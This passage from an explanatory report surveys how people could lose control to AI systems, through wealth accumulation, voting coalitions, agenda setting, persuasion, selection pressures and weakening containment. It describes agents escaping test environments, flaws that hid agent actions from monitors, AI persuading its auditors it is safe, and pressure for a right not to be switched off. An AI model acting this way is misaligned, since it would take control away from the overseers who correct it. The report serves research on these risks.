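The duties would also do little to stop AI systems from accumulating wealth peacefully. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while people's grows by 5 percent. After about 35 years, AI systems would own half of everything without having stolen anything or broken a contract. They could then outbid many households for land and energy. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this would be a success, because nobody attacked. Zvi expects this outcome if AI systems are allowed to own property.

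People could tax AI wealth heavily or limit how much of it a system may own, but a system that can keep very little has less reason to cooperate. The savings that give an AI system something to lose would also let it bid against people, so any limit has to leave it enough to care about without letting it dominate. Nobody knows whether such a limit exists, or whether it would stay the same as AI improved.

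Open ownership could at least make an AI system's power easier to see and reverse. If an AI system owned a warehouse in its own name, a tax office could see how much it owned and a court could take the warehouse away. If it ran the warehouse for an owner who had stopped paying attention, the official records would show only a human owner, and people might not notice that control had passed to the AI system.

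Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, because it will be hard to tell when the systems are about to become dangerous. US legislators don't seem close to trying this.

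## How people could lose collective decisions to AI

An AI system that came to control a warehouse would still have to obey laws made by groups of people. Councils, parliaments, boards and electorates decide many questions that no single owner can. Each has a rule for turning its members' wishes into a decision, so we can work out who could get a decision passed and how this changes when AI systems join the group or replace some of its members.

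### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), both at the US research institute RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. They model decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. On a five-member planning committee that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three votes are enough. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so the committee has ten of them.

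Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the planning committee, the coalitions are evenly distributed, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal ones. Each minimal coalition has three members, and every coalition is all human.

In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. One is that fewer people decide. If two members of the committee retire and nobody replaces them, two votes are enough to settle a question. If everyone but the chair leaves, the chair decides alone.

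Another route is that AI systems gain votes. Suppose the committee replaces its members with AI systems one at a time:

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, three people can decide without the two AI members only if all three agree. If a third AI member replaces one of the people, the two who remain need at least one AI vote to decide anything, while the three AI members can make any decision they agree on.

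The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest when the first AI members replace people, which makes it a sensitive warning sign but a misleading one in larger groups. In a 101-seat parliament with 20 AI members, fewer than one in ten million of the minimal coalitions would be all human, yet the 81 people could still outvote the AI members whenever most of them agreed. It seems more informative to ask when people lose the ability to decide alone and when AI systems gain it. In a group with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority, both happen when the same seat passes from a person to an AI system.

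Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be a mayor who has dismissed the council, which is power concentration, or an AI system that nobody can overrule, which is human disempowerment. The two cases have the same number and size of coalitions and differ only in composition. A club that can act only when every member agrees also has one minimal coalition, the whole club, so anyone monitoring for the end state would have to check the coalition's size as well as the number of coalitions.

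Composition can mislead as well, because it shows who has votes but not what determines how they vote. If three AI members vote as the chair instructs them, the chair controls the all-AI coalition in the table. If they are copies of one program and always vote alike, the other two members never affect the result, even though the table lists nine mixed coalitions. And if five people sign whatever their AI adviser recommends, all ten coalitions still count as human. Counting coalitions therefore tracks formal control well, but to find out who has effective control, we also have to ask whether the result would change if the people wanted something else.

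### Choosing the options

The third route is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but influences which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the system left out.

Suppose the planning committee has to choose a use for an empty site. All five members are people, and an AI system gives them a shortlist of two options. Their preferences are as follows:

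| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Park | Housing |
| Two | Park | Housing | Library |
| One | Housing | Library | Park |

Three members prefer the library to the park, four prefer the park to housing, and three prefer housing to the library, so each option would beat one of the others and lose to the other. The AI system can make any option win by leaving the one that would beat it off the shortlist. If it leaves off housing, for example, the library wins. Only people vote, and all ten minimal coalitions consist entirely of people, but the shortlist settles the result. The system would also determine the winner, without any bad intent, if it dropped the option with the least complete cost estimate.

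Showing the committee all three options may not help if the AI system also decides what to propose and when. Suppose housing is the existing plan, and the system can make two proposals in turn and ranks the library first, the park second and housing third. The library would lose to housing by three votes to two, so the system proposes the park first. The park passes, and the system then proposes the library, which beats the park. Even if members saw this coming, a majority would still vote for the park in the first round, because they prefer the library to the park. If they rejected the park, the system would propose it again in the second round, when it would pass and become the final result.

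Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analyse a general version of this problem in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. In their model, an agenda setter with no vote makes proposals to an odd number of voters, who decide by majority. Everyone's preferences are common knowledge. The setter has dictatorial power if it can adapt each proposal to earlier votes and the preferences are "manipulable". Preferences are manipulable, roughly, if for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer.

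Letting people make proposals too may not stop an AI system from controlling the decision. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002), in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, found that when members take turns to propose, the last proposer is effectively a dictator under a variety of natural conditions, in particular when enough members have a chance to propose. A committee that welcomed everyone's ideas and then asked an AI system for a final compromise could be giving the system most of the power.

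These results apply to particular kinds of disagreement. If a majority preferred the library to every alternative, the AI system could defeat it only by keeping it off the list, and a member who wanted it could ask why it was missing. The agenda setter also has to know what the voters want, which is easier with five colleagues than with a whole country.

Agenda control is also much older than AI. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) notes that groups often narrow their options before they vote, for instance through committee reports or a decision by the chairman. AI might change the scale, since one system could prepare shortlists for thousands of committees and leave out the same kind of option everywhere. A town can now find options its clerk overlooked by looking at what other towns did, but this would be harder if they all used the same system.

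### Persuading the voters

An AI system with no vote and no control over the options might still change what the voters want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well current systems do this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

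The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
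|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

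AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up, so a committee member can't assume that an adviser's errors will be obvious.

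The fourth experiment tested whether AI could affect what people do as well as what they say they think. An AI system and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. It is unclear how much more persuasive AI becomes when it tailors its message to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one earlier study in which messages adapted to someone's psychological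 profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

These results are probably less alarming for elections than they look. Few voters would spend 14 minutes debating a policy with a stranger unless someone paid them, and because the effect fades so much, the debate would have to happen shortly before the vote to influence it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. For government, that may matter more than the effect of a single conversation, because a minister could consult the same assistant every day.

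In all four experiments, people decided what the AI would argue for, so the results show that AI could be a powerful tool for whoever directs it. That is mainly a concern about power between people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Persuasion would shift power to AI if the systems argued for aims of their own, for example by convincing the people who audit them that they were safe. The experiments didn't test whether systems would do that, but they suggest that an auditor who relied on talking to the system would be easier to mislead than we might hope.

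### Following the advice

People can also give up their judgement without being persuaded to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over about a week in December 2025. They consider someone disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant that confirms a user's delusion, and a user who has the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and appears to send them unchanged.

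Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that people's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never tell it. Moderate or severe risk appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

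Claude models did the rating. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of their ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-step scale. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between topics.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so developers who train models to earn such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

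The study is about individuals, and most of the conversations had nothing to do with collective decisions, but one of its hypothetical examples shows how individual use of AI could affect them. Someone who values a local forest is short of time and asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect what the person thinks. One comment like this would do little harm, but a council that received 500 of them would know less about what its residents wanted, and might not realise it. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, so politicians may be doing something similar.

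Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. A minister's office that produced ten AI-drafted policies a week, each signed by a person, might therefore have more influence than one that wrote a single policy with care.

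For officials, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose officials in a benefits office reject 2 percent of an AI system's recommendations. If the system is wrong in exactly those cases, the officials catch every error and reject no correct recommendations. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, they miss at least four errors in five. A falling override rate could mean that the officials have stopped paying attention or that the system has improved.

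The office could tell these explanations apart by occasionally giving officials a recommendation it knows is wrong and counting how many they catch. It would have to correct any they missed before anyone lost a payment. The test would measure only whether officials notice mistakes. When the right answer depends on what people value, as in choosing between a library and a park, people may not agree on what counts as a mistake.

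### Albania's AI minister

MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes how Albania presented an AI system called Diella as its minister of public procurement, or government purchasing, in September 2025. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the state's website for public services. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it had no personal interests, which was meant to reassure people in a country with a long record of procurement scandals. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional".

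According to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama said that the AI system Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of how people would oversee it. If Diella had done this without effective oversight, a state decision would clearly have passed to AI. But MIR Online reports that the government will not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, presents using AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

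Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. In remarks quoted in *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to the original plan, people with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. This is a safeguard for a losing bidder who suspects a mistake, but it would work less well if there were far more decisions than anyone had time to check, as with the furniture company's purchases.

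Some critics think the danger is ordinary corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over manipulated tenders. These allegations are unproven, but if they are true, people were using the system to hide their own decisions.

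Albania therefore seems to be the reverse of the cases that worry Moon and Boudreaux, because the AI system has the title while people probably have effective control. Whether an AI system has a title is weak evidence of whether people have lost power to it. A program that sorted bids before any official saw them might have much more influence over procurement than an AI system with the title of minister, and it would attract much less attention.

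### How AI could give people more say

AI could also bring more people into collective decisions. A town might have left planning to a committee of five because nobody else had time to read the documents. If AI systems could translate and summarise them reliably, the town might let 1,001 residents vote instead. A majority would then need at least 501 people instead of three. Moon and Boudreaux's measures would count this as a gain for people, so in their model using AI doesn't always reduce people's influence.

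AI might also make voters better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which talking to an AI system increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. But they found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, so whether voters learn anything useful will depend on which systems they use.

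AI's effects should also be compared with politics as it is now. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* notes that 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion in 2016. Chatbots were not in wide use for most of that period, so something else must explain most of the decline. If AI helped citizens organise or understand what their government was doing, that benefit might outweigh the harm from weakened human judgement in many countries.

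Another hope is that AI could find compromises that people miss. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a mediator that suggests proposals for people to vote on against the status quo. In the simplest version, people vote for any proposal closer to what they want than the status quo is. Such a mediator could help a group that is stuck with an arrangement nobody likes.

It also gives the mediator a lot of discretion. Suppose a town has no night buses, and three councillors want to spend £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000 a year on them. If they vote as in the simple model, a proposal to spend £99,000 would pass by two votes to one, because the third councillor would clearly prefer it to nothing and the second narrowly would. A proposal to spend £1,000 would pass unanimously. In both cases, every councillor would have voted for the option they preferred. The worse the status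 quo is, the more freedom the mediator has.

The councillors could protect themselves by asking several independent systems for proposals and adding their own. If £50,000 were among the options, it would beat any other amount in a direct vote. On questions like the library, the park and the housing, where no option beats all the others, whoever made the last proposal would still have a lot of power. The town could have an elected chair make that proposal, whom voters could remove if they disliked the results.

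## Selection and preference in favour of AI

Towns, firms and ministries that use AI systems choose which ones to keep. If they keep the systems that seem to work best and others copy their choice, the systems that spread may have traits nobody asked for. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this is a form of natural selection and will tend to favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. People and AI systems may also favour AI more directly, for instance when a language model chooses an advertisement written by AI over one written by a person, or when users campaign to keep a chatbot they love.

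### Whether natural selection applies to AI

Natural selection can happen without genes whenever the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions hold: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks illustrates selection outside biology with web browsers. Each version built on the last, and users moved to the ones that worked better. Microsoft tied Internet Explorer closely to its other products, but users still left, and the company issued the final version in 2022. Its successor runs on the same underlying technology as the winning rival, Chrome.

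AI systems differ in the goals and limits people give them. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one might tell them not to get caught. The underlying models differ less, because a handful of developers supply most of the widely used ones. Selection therefore acts on fewer separate lineages than it usually does in a biological population, though firms can customise the same model in many ways.

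The easiest condition for selection to meet is that new AI systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a program exactly, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data and methods that worked before.

How fast a kind of AI spreads depends on what people buy, copy and imitate. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does seeming useful, gaining resources, or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one built into a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if the system has no aim of surviving. The furniture company's purchasing system has this advantage, because switching it off might stop production for weeks.

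AI probably meets all three conditions for natural selection, but so do browsers, which have mostly got better for their users. The argument therefore depends on which traits spread. Hendrycks expects selfish ones, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over someone's job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI.

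This definition is so broad that a system replacing a clerk on the employer's orders could be both selfish and perfectly obedient. So even if selection favours selfish AI, it might not favour AI that people can't control. To conclude that it does, Hendrycks also needs traits such as deception and rule-breaking to spread.

### Breeders and their competitors

Suppose 1 percent of AI purchasing agents break rules when they are unlikely to be caught. This makes them more profitable, so firms copy them 1.1 times as often as other agents in each round of replacement. Half of all agents would be rule-breakers after about 48 rounds, and 99 percent would be after about 96. Reaching 99 percent would take about 96 years if firms replaced their agents yearly, but less than two years if they replaced them weekly. Hendrycks stresses that generations of AI could be very short.

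Checks can reverse the result. If the rule-breakers' advantage is *s* and firms catch and withdraw a share *d* of them in each round, the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-keepers changes each round by a factor of

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*)

When rule-breaking gives a 10 percent advantage, it spreads only if firms catch fewer than about 9 percent of rule-breakers per round. If they catch 10 percent, it slowly dies out.

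In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a more general objection. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Developers can choose docile systems, much as breeders chose docile dogs. Human Progress makes the same comparison, saying that most dogs are friendly because breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression, and that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

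These critics still see a danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living things. He considers this worry better founded than the one that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that AI systems that copied themselves without permission would be more like feral dogs than domestic ones.

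Selecting AI systems may differ from breeding dogs because a breeder can see which dogs bite. According to *AI and Evolution*, people judge AI systems by their results, so they will copy systems that succeed by harmful or illegal means if they don't notice those means. Similarly, a breeder who never saw the dogs and chose among them only by how few burglaries their owners reported might breed very dangerous dogs.

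Competition also limits what the breeders can do. A firm may lose business to its rivals if it withdraws a profitable agent or pays for checks that they skip. In terms of the example, competition makes *s* matter more and tends to lower *d*.

Some evidence suggests that people already select for the wrong things. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower users. But developers have an advantage over dog breeders: copies of a model are identical, so finding one that deceives people is a reason to retrain or withdraw all of them.

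The breeder objection shows that evolution need not make AI systems harder to control, but it holds only while people can detect bad behaviour and afford to act on it. Hendrycks may be right about a market where they can do neither, and it is uncertain how close the AI market is to that.

### The production web

Selection can also work on companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or system causes it. In one of them, companies adopt AI management software, and the most automated companies make deals faster and negotiate more creatively. They increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once some of them can use robots to build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies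 outside it.

Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are too well defended, and people depend on them too much for basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines don't need.

The web resembles Scott Alexander's two firms that trade steel and mining robots, but Critch also explains why human owners might not keep it under control. At first, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board lets the chief executive act alone more often, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants its own company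 to be the only slow one. Critch regards this as a failure to bargain.

Christiano objected that the story seems to need AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company loyal to its shareholders could automate, trade and invest as fast as any other and still let them decide what to do with the proceeds. If food ran short, its owners would want it to secure some. Christiano also thought that a company would lose very little efficiency by preserving human values, so competition would not necessarily eliminate companies that did.

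Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small departures add up. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of a company's usefulness to people, about 37 percent would be left after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million.

This arithmetic assumes that every error makes things worse and that nobody corrects them. That seems unlikely for dividends, because shareholders would notice if the money stopped. It is more plausible for harm that nobody can trace to one company, such as the gradual loss of farmland. Competition alone therefore doesn't seem enough to produce the web. Owners must also have stopped checking, or be unable to agree on limits they all want. People have sometimes solved the second problem, for instance with fishing quotas, and Critch thinks researchers should work on how AI-run companies could solve it.

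### Experiments on AI preferring AI

The web would form more easily if automated companies preferred to deal with one another. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for a similar preference. They modelled their experiments on discrimination studies in which researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names. They varied whether a human or an AI had written the text, rather than the name.

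The study used 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of facts, so that the models could use the same information without seeing the original prose. Each model then had to recommend one of two items, which differed only in whether a person or a model had described them. The models saw every pair in both orders.

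People might also prefer the AI-written text because it was better. To check this, the researchers asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written what. These are the rates at which people and language models chose the AI-described item:

| Item | Text by | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
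| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The product result is also the most convincing, because people tended to prefer the human text. For films, the models were given only the title and year, so the two summaries may have contained different facts. The human baseline is weak throughout, because only six people judged each kind of item and none of them was a real customer.

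A published letter by Yu and colleagues suggested that AI may simply communicate well. *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) answered that this was why the researchers had asked human judges. If AI-written text is more effective only when the reader is an AI system, that is the problem they were looking for. They agreed that someone should repeat the test with more people.

The models seem to share a taste for a certain style, but the data don't show that they recognise and favour their own kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model gave extra preference to its own writing. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. A shared taste could still disadvantage people, perhaps more widely than self-preference would, since text that appeals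 to one model would tend to appeal to the others.

Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts determined the choice for a median of 40 percent of items in the runs that recorded this. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this effect would mostly push the results towards 50 percent, so the models' preference for AI-written text may be stronger than the table shows.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest later evidence is about hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, and had models including GPT-4o write new versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations,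 applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by 17 to 63 percent with simple measures, such as telling the models to ignore where a résumé came from or combining the models' votes with those of smaller models. An employer who knows about the bias can therefore reduce it, but many employers may not know.

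Academic review could have the same problem. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compares AI reviewers with people on 15 pairs of papers, each with one paper written by AI and one by people. Human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent, whereas AI reviewers favoured the AI-written papers. But the study used the pairs with the largest differences in the AI reviewers' scores, so these figures don't show how often human and AI reviewers would disagree about ordinary papers.

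Preferring AI-written text is different from trusting AI. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate human experts and algorithms, and all of them rated the experts as more trustworthy on average. But when the models saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm about 70 percent of the time in the task of predicting reoffending, even though the human and the algorithm were equally often the better predictor. Some of the effects reversed when the researchers repeated the work on six newer models in January 2026, so we should be cautious about applying any of these results to the latest systems.

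Models may also favour AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, courses, careers and start-ups. The models included AI in 75 percent of their five-item lists, usually in first place. That might be good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official data. Replacing an ordinary job title with a matching AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7 percent more. If many people followed such advice, more money and talent would go into AI than the facts justified.

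None of this requires AI systems to be loyal to one another. Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the preference could matter. If AI remains mainly an assistant, sellers and applicants will have to pay for AI writing help to avoid losing out, which hurts people who can't afford it. That would mostly shift power from some people to others. If AI systems also buy and sell for themselves, and people lack access to the best models, the same preference could gradually exclude people from doing business with them. The second case is more speculative, but it would give automated companies another advantage over human competitors.

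### What culture is selected for

Culture also changes by selection, because people repeat some ideas and forget others. An idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which led its followers into a war that killed millions of Germans and many other people.

Until recently, ideas needed people to survive and spread. A belief that ruined its followers would tend to lose them, or at least make others reluctant to adopt it. This protection has often failed, but it resembles the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues see in states and economies, because culture couldn't continue without living people. AI systems can now write, summarise, recommend and rewrite material, sometimes for other AI systems, so some ideas could spread because AI systems tend to pass them on, even if people gain little from them.

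A cake recipe, for instance, normally spreads because people like the cake. If AI assistants chose most recipes, a mediocre one might spread because its wording suited the assistants. It would soon stop spreading if people baked the cake and complained. Mistaken ideas would take much longer to correct if nobody could test them quickly, such as ideas about what makes a good marriage or which foreign country is a threat.

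People may also learn to want what AI systems offer them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. Developers can then train the next model on these people's decisions, and could mistake the AI system's bias for evidence of what people prefer.

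Xu and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to résumés, as applicants copy whatever style the leading models reward. So far, the evidence that AI systems select what spreads is mainly about style, and it would be dull if résumés became more alike, but it wouldn't be dangerous. It would be more worrying if AI systems consistently favoured particular values, especially ones that made people more willing to depend on AI. The experiments on text preference didn't test for that. People also still decide what much of AI is for, and a publisher whose AI-written articles bored its readers would lose them. The selection effect becomes stronger as AI systems make up more of the audience.

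### Loyalty to AI systems

Some people become attached to particular AI systems. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

This is a small example of the selection Hendrycks describes. GPT-4o stayed in use for about six more months because people were fond of it, and it didn't need a plan to survive. A developer who noticed this might make the next model as lovable, since attached customers are less likely to leave. Hendrycks expects some AI systems to take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and thinks this could lead governments to grant them rights, including a right not to be switched off.

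The protests are fairly weak evidence of political support for AI. The users wanted a company to keep offering a product, which doesn't mean they wanted AI systems to own property or make laws. Someone who loves one chatbot may also distrust the company that built it. The protests ultimately failed, and US politics has so far moved the other way, as the state laws against AI personhood show.

Some people support AI for reasons other than attachment to it. Hendrycks cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who described Google's co-founder Larry Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said it is okay that humans won't remain the crown of creation. Few voters may share such views, but people who build AI and hold them could have more influence than their numbers suggest.

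People who campaign to protect AI systems they love could weaken human control over AI, even if none of them want AI to have power. The effect would depend on the protection. Laws against animal cruelty, which people who loved animals campaigned for, gave animals no power, and laws that only stopped people from mistreating AI systems might turn out the same way. A right not to be switched off would be different, because switching a system off is one of the main ways people can stop it, and a capable AI system could do much more with that protection than a dog could.

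## What containment consists of, and what wears it down

The four layers of containment are technical limits on what a system can reach, the rules its developer adopts, the law, and finally the ability to switch the system off. Each weakens for its own reason. Technical limits get harder to maintain as software becomes more complex, competition gives developers a reason to relax their rules, legislation can take years, and people are reluctant to switch off something they depend on.

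No layer has to be perfect as long as another can make up for its failures. An agent that escapes a test environment may do little harm if its developer notices and stops it within minutes. If the developer is unwilling to stop the agent, a court could order the developer to do so. The danger is much greater when the layers fail together, which could happen if one cause, such as a race between companies, weakened several of them.

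### Technical limits and complexity

Containment can consist of rules that forbid an action or technical limits that make it impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, describes three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do. For an AI system at an electricity company, access is what the system can reach, such as maintenance records or the internet, and permissions are what it may do there, such as ordering parts. Criticality is the importance of what it works on, which is higher if it runs the grid than if it schedules holidays.

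Most of these limits are software, and nobody can be sure that all of it is sound. Suppose a test environment has 200 components, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an agent could exploit. The chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. A more capable agent raises the risk even if the software stays the same, because it can exploit flaws that a weaker one would miss.

OpenAI looked for such flaws in September 2026 by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in a data compression tool that several popular web programs use. The cause had been removed from the tool's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had been released. A company can therefore design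 its own safeguards carefully and still inherit a weakness from code someone else wrote. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The same capabilities can help defenders, since OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its agents found. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is somewhat reassuring, because an escape is much less dangerous if somebody sees it, but the company was reporting on its own test. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have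 hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

### Developers' rules and competition

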